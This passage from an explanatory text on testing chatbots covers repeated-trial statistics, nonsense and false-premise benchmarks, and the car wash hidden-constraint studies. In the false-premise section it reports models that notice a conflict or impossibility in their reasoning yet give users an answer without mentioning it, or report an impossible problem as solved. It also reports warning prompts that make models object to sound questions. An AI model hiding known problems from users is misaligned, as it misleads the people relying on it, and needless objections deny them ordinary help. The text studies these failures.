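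Before looking for a cause, Smith needed to know whether the answers had changed at all. If a model fails on a question with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails half the time therefore gives two good answers in a row a quarter of the time.

In January, GPT-3 gave one good answer in four tries about the stairs. With so few tries, the true rate of good answers could have been anywhere from about 1% to 81%. At 81%, GPT-3 would give two good answers in a row about two times in three, so the two good answers in March did not show that anything had changed.

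A clean run rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The cutoff is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for short runs.

| Good answers in a row | Failure rates ruled out | Chance of this run if the model fails 10% of the time |
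|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 78% | 81% |
| 5 | above 45% | 59% |
| 10 | above 26% | 35% |
| 30 | above 10% | 4% |
| 100 | above 3% | about 1 in 38,000 |

Showing that a chatbot fails a question less than 1% of the time requires about 300 good answers and no bad ones. Few people ask a chatbot the same question 300 times, so most reports that a failure is fixed are based on far fewer answers.

The tries also have to be independent. At temperature zero, you learn no more from a hundred tries than from one. Repeating a question within one conversation is not much better, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues.

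The overnight change in GPT-3's answer about grading was stronger evidence than its answers about stairs. Smith reported that the grading answer did not vary when he repeated the question on either day, but he didn't say how often he asked. Suppose he asked three times each day and got three bad answers followed by three good ones. If nothing had changed, every order of those six answers would be equally likely, and only one order in 20 puts all the bad ones first. With five tries a day, it would be one in 252. Several readers told Smith that he had mistaken random variation for a real change, which may be true of the stairs answers but is a poor explanation for the grading ones.

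Another mistake is to retest only the questions that failed. The blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the 2020 failures on the newer model and got four correct answers. But if a model randomly gets each question right half the time, about half of its failures will look fixed on the next try, even if nobody has changed the model. Davis and Marcus point out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that such a retest can find improvement but not deterioration.

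They reran 80 of their prompts on text-davinci-002, including those that had succeeded. It succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference well within chance for samples of this size. They agreed that its answers had become much less bizarre, but some correct answers had become wrong. In one prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3's answer for the number now on the log was seven in 2020 and five in 2022.

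### Telling an edited answer from a new model

Smith took the failure with the box and the match as confirmation that people were writing the answers. A list of prewritten replies would fail there, but so would a model that had learned unevenly. GPT-3 had been uneven in the same way in 2020. It wrote that a little grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice would kill the drinker, but answered correctly when Marcus and Davis posed the question as multiple choice.

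A commenter on *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a LessWrong post about the affair, inferred, as Smith had, that people had supplied some of the answers. Asked whether sour milk improves the taste of grape juice, GPT-3 gave the same firm no on every try, even at the highest temperature. But its answer about wine with sour cream was that it's a matter of taste, and when the commenter reworded the original question, the answer was that sour milk could make the juice "tart and refreshing". Again, fine-tuning that changed the answer for only some wordings would produce the same pattern. A constant answer also doesn't prove that somebody stored it, since a model can assign nearly all the probability to one answer.

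Questions nobody has sent before are a better test. Smith could have written forty new questions, asked twenty of them on 18 March, and asked all forty on the 19th. Correcting answers by hand would have improved only the answers to the twenty questions OpenAI had already seen, while a better model would have improved both sets about equally. If the answers varied only by chance, the first twenty questions would have received about as many good answers on the second day as on the first, though not always to the same questions. Fine-tuning on the questions OpenAI had seen is harder to recognise, because it could also improve answers to similar unseen questions.

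Running the old and new models side by side is simpler still. OpenAI kept its older versions available in 2022, so the reader of Gelman's blog could compare them. OpenAI now advises developers to run representative requests on both models before they switch. People who use a chatbot through an app often cannot choose the version, and asking the chatbot which version it is may not help. The voice mode that miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as three also misidentified its own version.

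## Can chatbots tell a nonsensical question from an unusual one?

Smith's questions to GPT-3 had obvious answers. In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker had asked it some that had no sensible answer, and it answered them anyway. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reproduces several of the replies: the sun has one eye, a quoit contains three bonks, and jumping from Hawaii to seventeen takes two rainbows. GPT-3 did well on Lacker's simple factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955.

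The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, and Hofstadter published the results in The Economist in June 2022. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

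His conclusion assumes that a system that knew what bridges are would object to the question. A person normally would, but might play along in a party game or bluff in an exam. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a habit of supplying answers could explain its responses, as could ignorance about bridges. If habit was the cause, a different instruction might be enough to change the responses.

### The "yo be real" prompt

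Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, had tried such an instruction in 2020 in response to Lacker. He added an introduction describing a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense questions. With these additions, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks.

GPT-3 was more likely to reject the question than to answer it, by a modest margin. It gave "yo", which began the rejection, a probability of about 36% as the first token of its reply, and "A", which led to an ordinary answer, about 18%. At temperature zero, GPT-3 would therefore reject the question every time. At a temperature of one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, nearly two-thirds of its replies would start with a different token.

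*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* extended the prompt to 13 example questions, five of them nonsense, and tried it on dozens of new ones. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including how much red weighs. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it wrongly rejected were ones it could not have answered, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is. It rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has but correctly answered that a chicken has two, so the prompt had not simply taught it to reject every question about eyes.

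The prompt had side effects, though. At first GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, and the error stopped after two sensible "How" questions were added. Other errors were harder to remove. One of the nonsense examples asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 also rejected a question about where people learn to play piano. It rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. The score of 29 out of 36 leaves these questions out, so it overstates how well the patch worked.

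### Davis's control

After Hofstadter's article, a LessWrong user called rictic revived the prompt and reported that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsense. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus in 2020, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he tried questions that were odd but meaningful (Davis, 2022).

Davis first changed the prompt. People say things like "yo be real" to nonsense, but also to questions they could not possibly know the answer to. The new prompt gave GPT-3 three options: answer the question, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 did not know the answer, or say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. It included one example of each.

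GPT-3 answered seven of his 25 questions, five of them correctly. It replied "I don't know" to fourteen and "yo be real" to four. Three of those four were meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address.

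Davis thought GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. His sample is too small to show much more. If GPT-3 had sorted questions only by how unusual they were, it should have rejected far more than four of them. The prompt included a question about the name of Lincoln's barber, with the answer "I don't know", which may have led GPT-3 to give that answer too often. When Davis tried some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, GPT-3 still rejected the same ones but gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know".

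A rough calculation shows why a warning about nonsense could cause such mistakes. Suppose that only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and that somebody wants to be 80% sure a question is nonsense before rejecting it. The odds that it is nonsense have to rise from 1:9,999 to 4:1, which takes evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. But one of Davis's three examples was nonsense. If a third of all questions are nonsense, the odds start at 1:2, and evidence only eight times as likely to appear in a nonsense question is enough. A strange combination, such as a hot dog stand near a Dutch landscape, might provide that much.

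GPT-3 may not have calculated anything like this. The example shows that a warning makes nonsense much easier to catch but also makes false alarms more likely. Hofstadter's questions included no warning, so good results with the prompt answer only part of his criticism.

Davis's experiment also shows why a patch should be tested on cases where the new behaviour would be wrong. A program that prints "yo be real" in reply to everything gets full marks on a test that contains only nonsense. Such cases matter more for a prompt than they did for A.L.I.C.E., because a line in a prompt can affect the reply to any message that follows, whereas a new category in A.L.I.C.E. changed the replies only to messages that fit its pattern. The best control is a minimal pair, two questions that differ only in a small detail that reverses the right answer, such as whether rocks or people are learning the piano.

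### Why models accept false premises

Most false premises are less obvious than a bridge crossing Egypt. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that there will be no treatment at this stage, and the person asks what the family should expect. A typical chatbot reply describes palliative care. It is sympathetic and mostly accurate, but it omits the most important fact, that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

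Training encourages replies like this in at least two ways. First, when a question and a reply appear in the training text, the reply usually answers the question. People seldom write down nonsensical questions, and many who see one ignore it, so objections are probably rare in the training data. Second, developers train the model on people's preferences, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. People usually prefer helpful replies, and a rater who does not know that lymphoma is treatable may give the reply about palliative care a high score.

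A model can give good medical answers and still miss many mistakes in the questions. When three cancer doctors scored answers to 25 real patient questions, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the social workers who had originally answered them. But it fully corrected only 15.4% of the false premises in a separate set of 585 questions. Zhu and colleagues had chosen those questions because models failed on them, so we can infer little from the second figure about how often patients get a misleading answer.

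Sometimes the model notices the mistake but does not mention it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a word problem that gives conflicting figures for the yarn Maria used, a quarter of a skein in one place and 182 yards in another. In its intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict and went back and forth between the two figures. It then chose one and gave the user an answer without mentioning the conflict. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap between what reasoning models recognise and what they tell users. The title of a 2026 paper, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, indicates that the gap persists.

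The form of a request also affects whether a model corrects an error. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) put false claims inside ordinary tasks, such as analysing why Bitcoin passed $200,000 in 2024 (it did not), and found that this made models less likely to correct errors they could recognise. This weakens Hofstadter's inference, because the same wrong reply can come from a model that missed the error or from one that recognised it and carried on with the task.

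### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models object to nonsense they have not been warned about. The current version, *BullshitBench v2*, has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real professional vocabulary and 13 techniques for producing nonsense, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong. One legal question concerns a board resolution's "fiduciary intensity", which is not a recognised legal measure.

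Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score each reply. Each model gives two points for clear pushback, one for a partial challenge and none for accepting the nonsense, and the benchmark averages the three scores. Arena, a company that compares AI models, says the judges agree about 80% of the time. Arena tested 88 combinations of models and reasoning settings and found rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91%. The table shows some of the changes between model generations.

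| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48%, higher than its successor. Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 78%, while the larger DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 13%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025.

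Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense and should not expect larger models to do so automatically. That is a reasonable reading of the differences in scores, although nobody can tell from the scores which part of Anthropic's training was responsible.

The scores also depend on what counts as a good reply. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its score is 34% if only clear rejections count, and 73% if partial challenges count too.

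*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 replies, argues that the benchmark mixes whether a model detects nonsense with how it then responds. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" was "not a standard legal term", then proposed a definition and a way to score it. All three judges gave the reply zero, the same score a model gets for noticing nothing.

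The critique searched the failed replies for explicit signs of detection, such as the word "nonsensical", and found them in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%. Giving each of those replies one point would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, on a scale that goes up to two, so this problem explains almost none of the gap between the two companies. The true effect may be larger, because a word search misses cases where a model detected the nonsense without saying so. Gostev's scoring is also defensible, because a user who receives a method for measuring fiduciary intensity may well use it, even if the model first questioned the term.

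The judges have biases. The OpenAI judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it.

High scores on BullshitBench may not carry over to other kinds of flawed request. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on flawed requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the information given to the model doesn't include type sizes. On average, the models detected about half of the flawed requests, though they usually diagnosed the flaw correctly when they did.

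Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed 58% of the flawed requests in *RPCBench* and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 60%, although Claude scored 91% on BullshitBench and Gemini scored 37%. Part of the explanation may be that *RPCBench* gives credit for noticing a problem even if the model goes on to help, while BullshitBench requires a firm rejection for clear pushback. The tasks also differ, since leaving out a type size is a different kind of flaw from relying on a bogus legal theory. Still, Claude's skill at rejecting professional-sounding nonsense gave it no visible advantage with requests that lacked support.

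### Does longer reasoning help?

Arena found that giving models more time to reason did not reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that this is because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra tokens to construct an answer.

The *Methodology Critique* blames the scoring instead. It compared 25 pairs of results for the same model at different reasoning levels. More reasoning helped in eight cases, hurt in eleven and made no significant difference in six. More reasoning also tended to make Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer, and the judges mark a reply down if the answer outweighs the objection. Across the pairs, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so in a simple linear model, changes in length account for only about 14% (0.38²)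 of the variation in score changes. Accepting a false premise also gives a model more to write about, so acceptance may cause the longer replies.

One of the critique's own examples also supports this. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question by saying that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and answered it at length. According to the critique, the second reply shows deeper understanding, but the first would be more useful to a lawyer who wanted to know whether the question made sense.

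Tests with different scoring have found similar problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models correctly decline to answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 81% of answerable questions right but recognised only 46% of the questions it should have declined. The ordinary Llama 3.3 model of the same size scored 78% and 66%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also recognised 66% of the questions it should have declined, so reasoning does not have to make a model worse at this. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models wrote far longer replies when a problem lacked necessary information, and usually still failed to reject it.

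### Do newer models reject sensible questions?

BullshitBench contains only nonsense, so a model could get full marks by rejecting everything. Nobody seems to have published a version of Davis's control, with odd but meaningful questions, for the models that now score well. Two studies used ordinary questions as controls and found few false alarms. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on the user's device invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models that discuss images, and they "corrected" true premises about 1% of the time. But Davis was concerned about unusual questions, and a model that mistakes strangeness for nonsense would easily pass both of these controls.

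A later version of *Cancer-Myth* is the closest modern parallel to Davis's experiment, because it tested a warning and also checked how the warning affected answers to sound questions. Without a warning, none of the models, which now included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of the false premises. Prompts that told the models to be careful, refined by an automatic optimiser, raised the figure to as much as 80%. But the models then claimed to find false premises in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed contained none.

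Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on how many patients' questions contain false premises. Suppose it raises the share of false premises corrected from 43% to 80%, but also makes the model object to 41% of sound questions, when it would otherwise object to none. If a fraction *q* of questions have false premises, the warning fixes 0.37 × *q* of all replies and spoils 0.41 × (1 − *q*), so it reduces the total number of errors only if *q* is above about 53%. However, the two errors aren't equally bad. A needless objection may confuse or worry a patient, while leaving a family to believe that nobody treats advanced lymphoma could lead to the mother's death.

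## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

The question about advanced lymphoma in *Cancer-Myth* rested on a false belief, and a good reply had to correct it. Other questions contain nothing false but leave out the fact that decides the answer. In February 2026, for example, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

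The short distance is the salient cue, since people usually walk if a place is only 50 metres away. The need to have the car at the car wash is a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that decides the right answer. A lot of practical advice depends on hidden constraints. For example, the nearest pharmacy is no use if it can't fill the prescription.

### The first tests

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put Kévin's question to each model through the software company Opper, asking it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 correctly chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models were right all ten times. Another 15 models were right some of the time, and the other 33 never were.

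A model that answers wrongly ten times in a row might still be right a quarter of the time, by the same arithmetic as for Smith's questions to GPT-3. Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it in ten tries, but at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can give it when prompted differently. In one of its wrong answers, it mentioned that you might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

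Some of the right answers were as poorly reasoned as the wrong ones. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, chose driving on the first try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the next ten tries, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

Many people said that humans would fail too, so Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options. Of them, 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten tries.

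### How newer models answer

In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) collected 89 answers between March and May 2026, mostly from consumer apps. He told the models that the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away. Fifty-five answers were right. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. The four answers given without reasoning had exactly the same wording, including the remark that driving "would be more trouble than it's worth". Four separate models are unlikely to produce identical text by chance, so the app may have been sending all four requests to the same model.

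Horrocks asked each configuration only once per round, which makes his comparisons over time weak. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached the right answer, then labeled the question a riddle and switched to walking. In May, its reasoning again labeled the question a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks attributes the change to an update, but one failure followed by one success could easily be chance.

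The same caution applies to Opper's later sessions, in which several models answer a question together. In one, *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 chose walking, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose driving. In another, all four chose driving. GPT-5.5 evidently does not always give the same answer. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

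Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, thinks the question no longer works as a test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* she says that models have learned the answer from discussions on Reddit. GPT-5.5's failures show that this is not true of every model, but it may be true of some, and Horrocks raises the possibility about Claude. A model that has read the answer may do no better when the question is about a tyre shop instead, and testing it only on the original question would not show this.

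### What distance does to the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied seven open-weight models, meaning models whose internal numbers anyone can download. With such a model, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated tries. For each question they calculated a score, the log-odds of walking against driving:

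*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable. A score of +2.2 means walking is about nine times as probable as driving, and −2.2 means the reverse.

When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between +2.2 and +13.8, and their scores favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which averaged −2.4 and whose scores favoured driving in all six.

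Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed and the sensible answer does depend on distance. If the hidden constraint determined a model's answer, the model's score for the car wash would stay below zero and hardly change with distance, since the car has to be there however long the trip is. Its score for the coffee shop would fall as the distance grew.

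In fact both scores fell, and along similar curves. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97 for every model. The car wash curve was simply lower, by a roughly constant amount. If δ is that shift, then approximately

*s*(car wash, distance) = *s*(coffee shop, distance) + δ

δ was negative for all seven models, so they did distinguish a car wash from a coffee shop. But the effect of the constraint was only added to the effect of distance, and at short distances the preference for walking was usually too strong for the constraint to overcome.

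| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint affected Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, by far the most, yet the model still recommended walking to have the car washed at every tested distance up to 800 metres. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer with a shift only a quarter as large, because its initial preference for walking was weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking only about two and a half times the probability of driving. If its preference for walking to the coffee shop had been as strong as Qwen3-32B's, the same shift would have left it with a score of about +5.9, and it would have failed.

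A flat curve is a strict standard, however. A sensible person might be slightly less sure about driving from 10 metres away than from 100 kilometres, since they might want to walk over and check the queue first. A right answer requires only a score below zero, and on the car wash alone, GPT-OSS-120B's score stayed below zero at every distance.

The stronger evidence is that GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash depended on a balance that small changes could upset. When Li and colleagues asked it about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, the shift shrank to −0.5 and the model preferred walking in two of the six phrasings. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason along with the choice, it chose driving only once in ten tries.

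These measurements describe only the answer a model would give without writing any reasoning first. They show how that answer depends on the question, but Li and colleagues did not trace the calculation inside the model.

Cues other than distance can also mislead models. In a separate set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues also used cues such as a low price or a quick method. For 19 scenarios, they wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

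### Do the models know that the car has to be there?

Models usually recognize that the car has to be at the car wash if someone asks about it. In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking on all 20 tries when it had no system prompt. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. That question reveals most of the answer, but a model could not have made much use of it without knowing what a car wash does.

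*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with harder material. The researchers wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to make each one look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to produce a plan 54.8% of the time. Models correctly refused less often when a request contained more numbers. On 44% of the requests, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, recognised the impossibility but produced a plan anyway. When asked about the relevant facts without the task, models could often state the ones they had failed to use. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

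The result agrees with Hu and colleagues' explanation of errors on everyday questions. If a model has a fact but fails to use it, stating the fact in the question should help, and for some models it does. Li and colleagues inserted a clause that stated the constraint without giving the answer, for example that a couch was far too heavy to carry. As a control, they inserted an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's grey fabric. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and by 12 points more for GPT-OSS-120B. Models that rarely missed the constraint gained little.

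### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test without taking the car into account. To catch this, Li and colleagues pair each question with a second one where the constraint doesn't apply. For example, walking is fine if the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answers "drive" to both questions recommends driving whether or not the car is needed. Sonar's argument about food and pollution would apply equally well to the gift card, so a paired question would probably have exposed the flaw.

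Let *p*(A) be the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action, such as driving, when the constraint is active. Let *p*(R) be the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

A model that always gets both versions right has an *S* of 1. One that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that chooses between driving and walking with equal probability scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

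On a set of 100 pairs called CORE-100, GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 100% and 18% of the time, for a selectivity of 0.82. The two models differ by 8 points on the ordinary score and 21 points on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude usually acted on a constraint that did not apply.

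The ordinary score, which counts only the active versions, overstates a model's accuracy when the model invents constraints more often than it misses them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 on the active versions, but its average accuracy across both versions, (1 + *S*)/2, was about 0.81. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested on CORE-100 scored higher on the active versions than on this average, by 4 to 11 points.

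Selectivity counts both errors equally, although one is often more serious than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card is wasteful, but you still get the card, whereas walking there to wash the car accomplishes nothing. A user who only wants workable advice might reasonably prefer a model that is too cautious. Selectivity measures only whether the model's choice depends on the constraint.

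### The design and results of CORE-100

The two versions in each pair had to be nearly identical, because otherwise a model might react to a difference other than the constraint. In one pair the only change is from "couch", which needs a vehicle, to "lamp", which a person can carry. On average the versions differ in length by a quarter of a word. They are minimal pairs, like the questions about rocks and people learning the piano, and the version without the constraint serves the same purpose as Davis's odd but meaningful questions.

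Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios. For each version of a scenario, five of 22 trained annotators chose the better action, and no annotator saw more than one version of the same scenario. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and two further checkers confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. They finalized each batch of questions before testing any model on it. Each model then answered every question seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

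Li and colleagues used a simple program to read the models' choices, which turned out to be important. When they asked GPT-5.4 to grade a sample of answers and gave it a description of the original constraint, it applied that constraint even to the constraint-free versions and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to them as wrong. Without the description, it agreed with the program every time.

The annotators chose the action that respected the constraint 96.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it did not, for a selectivity of 0.87. This is a generous estimate of human performance, because the researchers kept only scenarios that these same annotators mostly agreed on.

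The last column of the table covers only the 16 scenarios of the car wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination.

| Model | *p*(A) | *p*(R) | Selectivity | *p*(A) on car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
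| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the annotators, and the margin is too small to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for its selectivity is 0.82 to 0.92.

The models missed constraints mainly in scenarios of the car wash type. Averaged over all ten models, *p*(A) was 0.73 for these scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other type, such as a tool that cannot do the job or a shop that does not offer the service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The 16 scenarios of the car wash type account for almost all the constraints GPT-5.4 missed. Li and colleagues did not preregister the breakdown by type, but the same weakness appeared in the 500-prompt set.

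Nobody knows why models have so much trouble when an object has to be at a particular place. One possibility is that the car wash question mentions the car but not its location, so the model has to infer both where the car is and that it has to be moved. In the couch question, the model only has to know that couches are heavy.

### Prompts that seem to fix it

Jo came across the car wash question while working on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate recommended driving, although every chatbot Jo had tried recommended walking, and Jo wanted to know which part of InterviewMate's long system prompt was responsible. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a distance of 100 metres and 20 tries per prompt.

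| System prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these and retrieved background | 100% |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a method that job candidates use to structure their answers. Jo credits the task step, because once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, driving follows easily. The task statement was about the car in all 17 successes with STAR and no user facts, and about the person in the three failures.

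A few weeks later, after its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, InterviewMate itself began to recommend walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the short STAR prompt produced the right answer in all 100 tries with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside the long prompt, the same STAR instructions produced no right answers in 20 tries with one user profile and six in 20 with another.

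Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. One reply recommended walking, and only then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash. The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, while the short one told it to give practical advice. The experiment does not separate the effect of that role from the effect of giving the conclusion first.

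Both of Jo's studies used a single question with the constraint in place. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that detects the constraint from one that recommends driving more often whether or not the trip requires a car. Suppose a prompt raises *p*(A) from 0.80 to 0.95 and *p*(R) from 0.20 to 0.35. The ordinary score improves by 15 points, but selectivity stays at 0.60.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on CORE-100 with four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. If no prompt had any effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The researchers therefore required the smallest *p*-value to stay below 0.05 after multiplying it by twelve. Only one result met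 this standard (0.0032 × 12 = 0.038), which was that breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.88. Six of the twelve estimated effects were negative.

For GPT-5.4, listing the necessary conditions left *p*(A) almost unchanged but raised *p*(R) by 0.05. A fourth prompt, which Li and colleagues analysed separately, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's *p*(R) by 0.31 but hardly changed *p*(A), so the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Testing that prompt only on questions like the original car wash one would have missed this harm.

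But extra caution does not explain every apparent improvement. On the set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both on questions that had the constraint and on those that didn't. That set used free answers, looser pairs and different grading, and Li and colleagues could not tell which of these differences was responsible for the result.

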